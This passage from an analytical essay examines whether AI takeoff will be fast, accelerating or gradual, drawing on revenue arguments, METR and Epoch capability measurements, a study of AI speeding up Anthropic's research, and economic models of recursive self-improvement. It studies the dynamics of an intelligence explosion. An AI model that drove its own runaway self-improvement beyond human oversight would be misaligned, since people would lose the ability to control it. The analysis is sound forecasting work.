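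Byrnes compared Christiano's procedure to trying to derive the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. The law doesn't determine the half-life, but it would be wrong to conclude that every value from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely. A physicist would estimate the half-life from other things they know, and would not doubt conservation of energy whatever the result. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

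Christiano answered that predicting a fast takeoff also means making a claim about the software that precedes it. If language models transform the economy first, the takeoff has been slow, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Byrnes must therefore believe that their impact will stay below something like $10 trillion a year. He could doubt only the growth from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, in which case revenue would be no evidence until it reached $1 trillion. Christiano asked, "What principle makes an impact of $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible?"

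Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI could level off at about the impact of the internet or the printing press. He also thought the bottom of Christiano's range was far too low. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Anyone could have predicted that AI revenue would eventually reach $1 billion a year, so reaching that level should not count in favor of the slow view. The controversial prediction was that revenue would grow to more than $100 trillion a year.

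The size of the update depends heavily on this disagreement. Applying Christiano's method to other ranges, with revenue at $105 billion a year, gives the following factors:

| Where the fast view expects AI revenue to be when takeoff comes | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's range) | 3.0 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.0 |
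| $60 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1.0 |

The second row uses a higher limit that Christiano offered as a more generous alternative. The fourth row starts at the size of the translation industry and gives almost no update.

Byrnes is right that an opponent can't make up a forecast for him and then count its failure against him. But Christiano is right that a view with no forecast for the years before takeoff can't be tested during those years, and that people who hold it should at least say what level of revenue would change their minds. A factor between 1 and 3 is a fair summary of how far smooth progress should move belief, and the lower end suits anyone who already expected narrow AI to become a large industry.

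The two also disagreed about whether revenue adds anything to what people can see AI doing. Christiano wrote that it had not been obvious that systems trained to imitate people would handle customer support or write useful code, and that revenue was a reasonable indicator of how general the automation was. Byrnes answered that anyone surprised by the abilities of language models should change their mind because of those abilities, but he doubted that he learned anything more from the $1 billion. Earlier in the thread, Christiano had estimated that rapid growth in abilities, revenue and investment was nearly certain if deep learning was going to transform the world, and had about a 25% chance otherwise, so seeing that growth should multiply the odds of transformation by about 4. His own belief that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, which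 is a factor of 3 in odds.

### Early revenue and the acceleration model

This argument doesn't apply to the choice between acceleration and gradualism. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is itself an acceleration view, and it becomes more likely relative to the jump view because it predicts a great deal of revenue before growth explodes. Davidson's model predicts the same. In the model, takeoff starts when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is worth about $10 trillion a year by Davidson's conversion of $500 billion a year for each 1% of tasks. Someone who believed the model should therefore have been almost certain that revenue would pass $100 billion before takeoff started.

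The model also includes heavy investment before takeoff. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, which speed up AI progress. This requires only that investors believe in AI, so a boom in spending does not show that AI is contributing much to its own development.

Most gradualists can accept the same revenue. They doubt that AI's help with research will compound, but AI could sell well without that compounding. Christiano's factor of 3 against the jump view therefore raises the probabilities of acceleration and gradualism in the same proportion, so the odds between them don't change.

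High revenue is evidence against AI levelling off at a modest size. Anyone who expects gradual progress because they expect an early plateau should therefore consider acceleration more likely as revenue grows. But the gradualist view defined here is that AI keeps improving as fast as its inputs allow, which does not require a plateau at any level of revenue.

### Has takeoff begun?

If takeoff has not started, evidence about its speed might not exist yet. This question came up in a 2025 LessWrong discussion started by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The discussion concerned a chart of intelligence, published by Yudkowsky in 2008, that places a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. Yudkowsky had just conceded on social media that he had underestimated the distance between them. He added that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year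 history, or about five years, and had arguably reached the "village idiot" level only with OpenAI's 2024 models.

Shlegeris had long considered the chart the clearest example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about how AI would develop. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he had in mind. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by the order in which doublings of world output occur, but no such doubling had happened, and AI had not noticeably affected world output. Scholl argued that takeoff in this sense had not begun, so there had been little chance to learn whether it would be slow.

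Another participant thought that takeoff had begun, under conditions nobody had modelled. The participant pointed out that AI was already better than most people at some things and much worse at others, and that it was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Scholl replied that this would support the fast-takeoff view. Christiano had expected AI to raise annual economic growth to something like 50%, years before it raised growth to 100%. If takeoff was under way and would be over in a few years, the world would not have been transformed beforehand, and Christiano would call that a fast takeoff.

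Whether Scholl is right depends on the claim being tested. His argument holds for the dispute between acceleration and gradualism, which is about how long takeoff will last. Davidson defines takeoff as starting at 20% automation, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic corresponds to about 0.2%. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, takeoff has not started, so no one can have measured its length.

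It is less convincing as a defence of Yudkowsky's earlier prediction. He once wrote that AI would probably make a fast, local leap far beyond everything else, by which he meant within weeks or hours. Shlegeris, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, understood him to mean that AI would go from being almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. AI systems have now spent years doing some intellectual work well without overpowering anyone. This was unlikely under Yudkowsky's forecast, so it is evidence against that version of the jump view even if takeoff has not started.

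Some defended the chart by arguing that language models are an unusual case. On this view, learning from human writing takes them quickly to roughly human level, but further progress is slow because good examples of expert thinking are scarce. An AI that learned in some other way might still cross the human range in one jump. This defence has the same weakness as Byrnes's similar reply about revenue, because it preserves the jump view by applying it only to systems that do not exist yet. Others answered that measured performance had kept improving steadily as companies added computing power, with no sign of slowing near human level.

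AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so Yudkowsky won the one bet that he and Christiano had managed to agree on. Christiano had put the chance of this at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 2. The revenue evidence favours the other side by a comparable factor of 1 to 3.

### What smooth progress reveals within the acceleration model

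Someone who is confident of acceleration can still learn from smooth progress how long takeoff is likely to last. That depends partly on the effective FLOP gap, the amount by which effective compute must grow between 20% and full automation. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be any whole number of orders of magnitude from one to eight, Davidson's plausible range, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The average gap is then 4.5 orders of magnitude, so takeoff should last 4.5 years on average. If AI reaches 20% automation and still can't do everything three years later, gaps of one, two and three are ruled out. The remaining gaps average 6, so the expected length of takeoff rises to 6 years.

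A long spell of partial automation is therefore evidence for a wide gap and a slow takeoff. It is not evidence for or against the existence of the feedback loop, because this example compares only acceleration models with different gaps.

AI has not yet automated 20% of tasks, so nobody can make this update in full, but the years since 2023 allow a rougher one. By Davidson's conversion, AI revenue of $1 billion corresponds to 0.002% of tasks and $105 billion to 0.2%. AI's share grew about a hundredfold while effective compute, if it kept to its earlier trend, grew by three orders of magnitude or slightly more. At the same rate, another hundredfold increase, to 20%, would take about three more orders of magnitude. That would bring the largest training run to around 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which was also Davidson's best guess for 20% automation.

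The agreement is partly luck. Companies take time to adopt AI, so revenue understates what AI could readily do, and the true threshold may be lower. Still, AI's usefulness has grown over several orders of magnitude of effective compute, which makes the narrowest gaps seem less likely. Years of modest commercial use would be surprising if almost all tasks then became feasible within a single order of magnitude.

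Rapid progress towards human-level performance has the opposite effect. It suggests that full automation needs less training compute than Davidson assumed, which leaves less room for a wide gap. The largest training runs are now near 10²⁹ FLOP in the same units, and AI does less than 20% of tasks. The gap can therefore be up to seven orders of magnitude if full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP, but must be less than two if it needs only 10³¹. In the second case, at one order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last less than two years even without any help from AI.

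The same smooth record can therefore support a slower or a faster takeoff. The gradual growth in AI's usefulness is a reason to widen the gap, which implies a slower takeoff. But AI has also mastered difficult problems quickly, which is a reason to lower the training requirement and expect a shorter takeoff that begins sooner. Both inferences are reasonable, and they have to be made together because a low requirement limits how wide the gap can be.

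Smooth progress is almost no evidence about the returns to research, r, which determine whether fully automated research keeps accelerating. While AI does only 5% of the research, the feedback loop adds little to software growth whether r is 0.7 or 1.25. If software triples every year and the measurement error is 0.5, the expected Bayes factor between these two values from a year of data would be about 1.002.

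## Has AI progress already sped up, and would that tell the views apart?

Benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, and progress in Anthropic's models appears to have sped up again since late 2025. The acceleration model predicts a speed-up sooner or later, but these speed-ups support it only if AI's help with research caused them, and the shape of the curve can't show whether it did.

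### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays constant. It grows hyperbolically if, for example, its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The hyperbolic curve becomes vertical at a definite date. If that date is year 10, the growth rate after t years is 1 / (10 − t). The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same size and growth rate.

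| Year | Growth rate of hyperbola | Size of hyperbola | Size of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 10 | 2.5 |

The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. An exponential growing about 14% a year matches the first five years to within 6%, an error much smaller than the noise in measurements of AI progress.

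A growth rate can also rise without the growth being hyperbolic. The rate could keep climbing in equal steps, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, in which case the curve would keep getting steeper but never become vertical. It could also rise once and then stay at the new level. A gradualist can accept a single rise, since a new technique or a larger budget would produce it.

### Ord on feedback loops that take time

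In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies these differences for AI that helps to build better AI. He asks which feedback loops lead to a vertical asymptote, the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite. He doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. An asymptote in a model means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

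Many models of this feedback use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is the capability of AI, k is a constant and p determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, there is always an asymptote. In these models, therefore, any growth that outpaces every exponential must also become infinite at some date.

Ord shows that this result comes from setting dA/dt to a power of A. If dA/dt is A × log(A) instead, capability eventually overtakes every exponential but has no asymptote. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from each other's work.

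He also gives a general test. If capability grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is an asymptote only if this total is finite. Few functions grow faster than every exponential and still have an infinite total, so Ord's exception matters little at this stage.

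An AI system has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. But in 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets the condition. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings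 into four years. The gain from each trip around the loop can also shrink, as long as the total gain grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI can redesign its scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model) in seconds, but better pretraining methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He thinks growth could plausibly rise from a human pace to a much faster one as AI shortened the loop, hold steady there, and then slow as capability neared a limit.

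Ord's results make a rising growth rate weaker evidence of an unlimited explosion. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of f, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. Ord still regards increasing returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that companies might have to report their generation times.

The results are much weaker evidence against the acceleration model, because Davidson's definition of takeoff requires a few years of steeply rising growth but no asymptote. Ord himself points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

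Whether progress counts as speeding up can also depend on the scale. The best chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard player rating, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their strength has grown exponentially. Time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, have a related problem. A model that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

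### What METR and Epoch AI have measured

METR's estimates of how quickly time horizons double depend heavily on the period measured. The second and third rows come from its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The last column is calculated from these estimates.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
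| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8-fold |

The later readings come from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic. Their periods overlap, and the shorter ones contain few models. METR's original study noted that doubling times might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, points out that this estimate rested on six data points. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. That is a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

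The more serious limit is that METR's tasks take a skilled person at most about 16 hours, and METR considers time-horizon estimates above that unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Time horizons therefore stopped being informative about the best models at about the time AI's help with research might have begun to matter.

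The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability score for each model. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so it does not depend on those tasks alone. Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

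The two measures show similar trends. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon doubles every four months, and at the earlier rate of about 8 points, it doubles every seven or eight. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule presumably comes from comparing the two measures.

The ECI growth rate nearly doubled once and then stayed level for two years. A strengthening feedback loop should have kept raising it, so this pattern looks more like the arrival of a new method.

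### Reasoning models came before much AI help

The obvious candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst argues that this kind of training could have produced a temporary acceleration because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. A fourth year at that pace would take it past 100%, so from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and predicts a return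 to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

The ECI also began to rise faster before AI was helping researchers much, so AI is unlikely to have caused the change. Popst doubts that AI sped up any researcher at the leading companies before the coding models of autumn 2025, which came about 18 months after the change. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025.

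The 2024 speed-up is therefore almost useless for deciding between acceleration and gradualism, because both views allow a new training method to raise the rate of progress. That the faster rate has lasted is slightly more informative, because the argument from reinforcement learning implies that the speed-up should fade. ECI growth had not clearly slowed by September 2026, but the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

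### Growth accounting

Economists separate such causes with a standard method called growth accounting. They estimate how much each measured input contributed to growth, subtract those contributions, and attribute the rest to better technology or other unmeasured factors.

Checking whether AI has already sped up its own progress takes two steps. The first is to subtract growth in computing power from growth in effective compute, which leaves the improvement in algorithms. By Davidson's estimates for the decade before takeoff, that is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The second is to account for the other inputs to that improvement, since companies also hired more researchers and gave them more chips for experiments. Only the part that these inputs don't explain could be due to AI's help.

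The second step can make a large difference. On Davidson's figures, software grows by 31% a year when AI does none of the research and human research input grows by 25% a year. If companies raised the growth of human research input to 40% and kept it there, software growth would eventually reach 50% a year, a 60% speedup with no help from AI.

Spending did grow very quickly. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On their account, faster progress is partly due to much larger budgets.

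Whatever remains after the subtraction could reflect AI's help. It could also reflect better training data, a lucky discovery or a benchmark that happens to suit the newest models, and the remainder would look the same in each case.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is already helping to improve itself but that this will not cause a runaway explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

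Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's record of its models' performance on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. METR's comparable figure for Mythos Preview was three hours. From ECI scores, Naam extrapolates a figure of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 16 times as long as the figure for the research tasks.

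Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but the comparison still shows how badly benchmark results can overstate what AI does unaided in a working laboratory. He also argues that diminishing returns weaken the loop, because each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign yet that overall progress was accelerating.

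The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's progress at AI research to resemble its progress at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in trying easy ideas that people have missed. If he is right, models could improve quickly at research tasks even after a period of no progress. But checking a formal proof takes a computer almost no compute, while testing a promising training method may take a great deal.

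### METR's study of Anthropic

A stronger reply to Naam came on 5 November 2026, when METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

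METR also partly separated AI's contribution from that of other causes, as growth accounting requires. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

This answers Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration. The 15-minute figure may also matter less than he thought. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic told METR the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and an assistant that often needs correction can still save a great deal of time.

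There are reasons for caution about the number itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that AECI may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. The public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once with Mythos and was otherwise unchanged, though thezvi rejects that interpretation.

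Todd had noticed a similar discrepancy earlier in the year. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that the indexes differed because Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. Those skills are especially useful for AI research, but companies have also concentrated their training on them. The estimated acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the supposed break. Anthropic's fits for Mythos gave an acceleration of 1.9 times with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break one model later.

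Outsiders can't check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The redacted details would show whether AI caused the acceleration, so the estimate of 80% deserves much less confidence than the measured 1.9.

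Taken at face value, the study's results suggest that Naam underestimated the feedback loop but was right that it is too weak to sustain itself. In Davidson's simplified formula, feedback multiplies software growth by 1 / (1 − r × f), where f is the share of research that AI does, and the loop sustains itself when r × f reaches 1. If Naam's "five to ten times too weak" means that r × f is between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback should speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. On METR's figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast and implies an r × f of about 0.4. The loop would then be two to three times too weak to sustain itself, rather than five to ten.

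This conversion is rough. The formula assumes that growth has stabilized, but a one-off improvement in tools can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Suppose AI doubled every researcher's output once and then stopped improving. In Davidson's framework, with research input otherwise growing by 25% a year, the rate of software progress would double immediately. As cumulative research grew, the rate would fall to 64% above its old level after one year, 44% after two and 23% after four. A year of doubled progress could therefore come from a gain that never compounds.

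METR's result is strong evidence against a gradualist view that AI would make no difference to the pace of research. But many gradualists accept that AI makes researchers more productive, and for them the important question is how much of the research AI was doing when progress doubled. An r × f of 0.4 would mean about a third of the research if r is 1.25, and about 60% if r is 0.7. The smaller share would favour a later acceleration, because far more of the feedback would still be to come.

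Some forecasters reacted more strongly. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and that Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. thezvi thought the updates went in the right direction but warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Observations of past progress are noisy, and small changes in an estimated acceleration can move a predicted date by years.

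### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists looked for an approaching acceleration before language models existed. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether advances in computing were about to sharply accelerate economic growth. He modeled how this could happen and compared the model's predictions with economic data.

The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital such as computers can replace labour. In a typical simulation that Robin Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms replace labour so readily that capital receives a growing share of income. Capital is the fast-improving input, so growth accelerates as its share rises, even though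 the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this. The table gives their substance.

| Measure | If a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowed down |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | rose slowly |
| Price of capital goods | falls faster and faster | no acceleration |
| Capital relative to output | rises faster and faster | no acceleration |
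| Information technology's share of capital | rises towards 100% | rose slowly |
| Wage growth | speeds up | no acceleration |

Four of the six predictions failed. The two shares moved in the right direction, but slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. A revision (Nordhaus 2017) and the journal version (Nordhaus 2021) address the same question, and the journal version reaches the same conclusion.

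Nordhaus's method has a clear advantage over arguments from a single curve. He said in advance which way each of several quantities should move, so one noisy measurement could not decide the result. The method is weaker when used to extrapolate to a date. If capital's share has risen slowly, projecting the same pace gives a distant singularity, but his own model predicts that the changes will accelerate. Extrapolating from the first five years of the hyperbola above would mislead an observer in the same way.

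His tests also cover the whole economy, so they would miss an acceleration in AI research until it had spread to wages and investment. The failed predictions were reasonable evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but we can infer very little from them about whether automated AI research would later cause one.

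## What decides whether automated research keeps speeding itself up?

Once AI does all AI research, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps speeding up if the returns to research, r, are above 1, and the speed-up fades if r is below 1. AI does not yet do all of this research, and two papers from autumn 2026 work out the threshold for partial automation.

### Where the threshold comes from

Most models of AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

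g(A) = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of software, g(A) is its growth rate, I is the research input per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β and λ are both 1, a given percentage improvement takes twice as much work once software is twice as efficient.

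Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if growth in research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which requires λ × g(I) = β × g(A). Therefore g(A) = (λ / β) × g(I), so r = λ / β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips, P, stays the same. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so I becomes A × P, and the equation turns into:

g(A) = θ × P^λ × A^(λ − β)

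Only A changes on the right-hand side, so better software raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β (r above 1) and lowers it if λ is smaller. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. If β is 1.43 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 26%.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through both cases with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many systems.

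In the first case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18). The growing workforce finishes them in 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so progress slows. In the second case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers (2, then 3, then 4.5), and the workforce finishes them in 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1. The total stays below 8 months however many doublings follow, so efficiency would become infinite by then if nothing outside the model stopped it. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work per doubling. By the definition above, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

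Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They guess that full automation might shorten this to a month or two, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The table starts from a doubling time of one month and sets λ to 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
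|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 8 |
| 1 | the same | 12 |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 20 |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | infinitely many within 8 months |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters less at first than it does later. The first three doublings take 3.2 months if r is 0.9 and 2.8 months if r is 1.1, a difference too small to detect with current measurements. Even an r of 0.7 gives a 32-fold improvement in ten months. Eth and Davidson roughly compare this to a year of progress in the best AI systems today, from software and hardware combined. A gradualist whose only argument is that r is slightly below 1 should therefore still expect a burst of very fast progress after full automation. The burst would fade less than the table suggests if companies kept adding chips.

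### Estimates of r

The Jones equation treats human and AI researchers alike, so past human research can provide estimates of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods that much of the later work relies on. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of output by that of research input. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. A fuller statistical model gave about 0.25. If AI research had returns like these, full automation would produce only a brief speed-up.

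Estimates for software are much higher. Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates for computer vision and several other fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also covers language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Source |
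|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | not given | Eth and Davidson |

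Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates from Epoch AI researchers. The estimates are above 1 for language models and computer vision, the two fields closest to the systems that would do the research, and this is some evidence for acceleration. But Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and they call for experiments.

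λ and β are hard to estimate separately, partly because research input and output usually grow together. Their correlation in the US productivity data is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data worth only about three independent observations for that purpose. They could not even reject a λ of zero, an implausible value that would mean more research input had no effect on productivity. This shows how much the estimates depend on assuming the equation is right.

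A bigger problem is deciding what counts as research input. Progress in chess software, for instance, could come from the few people who work on the best programs or from everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller, and faster input growth gives a lower estimate of r for the same progress.

The growth rates that Tadepalli collects show how much this matters. His central estimate is that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, or 0.92 in natural logs. Dividing this by three possible measures of input growth gives three very different results:

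| What counts as research input | Growth per year (natural logs) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies and their chips for experiments | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The sector-wide figure is probably too high, because leading companies make many of the improvements and their staff has grown much faster than the sector's. But these companies also use ideas from outside, so the company figure may be too low. An r somewhat above 1 seems more likely than not, though the evidence is also compatible with a value below 1.

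The computer vision estimates also concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of automated researchers in the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use cheaper training to build larger and more capable models, which could make the feedback stronger than the estimates suggest. This is reasonable, but it holds only if more capable models do better research.

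### When AI does only part of the research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the assumption of full automation with a quantity that researchers could measure today. Their paper uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three of them is greater than 1:

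returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each factor corresponds to one step in a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of these factors. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay constant.

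The first factor is r. In the simple model above, with full automation, the other two factors multiply to 1, so the condition is r > 1. In Davidson's simplified formula, they multiply to f, AI's share of the research, so the condition is again r × f > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate roughly what it would take for automated research to keep speeding itself up. They set r, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research input, at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. From data on how ECI scores rise with training compute, they estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to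 sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of 0.065 fits the observed trend fairly well. Tripling algorithmic efficiency every year would add about 7 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add another 9 or 10. The total of about 17 is slightly above the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

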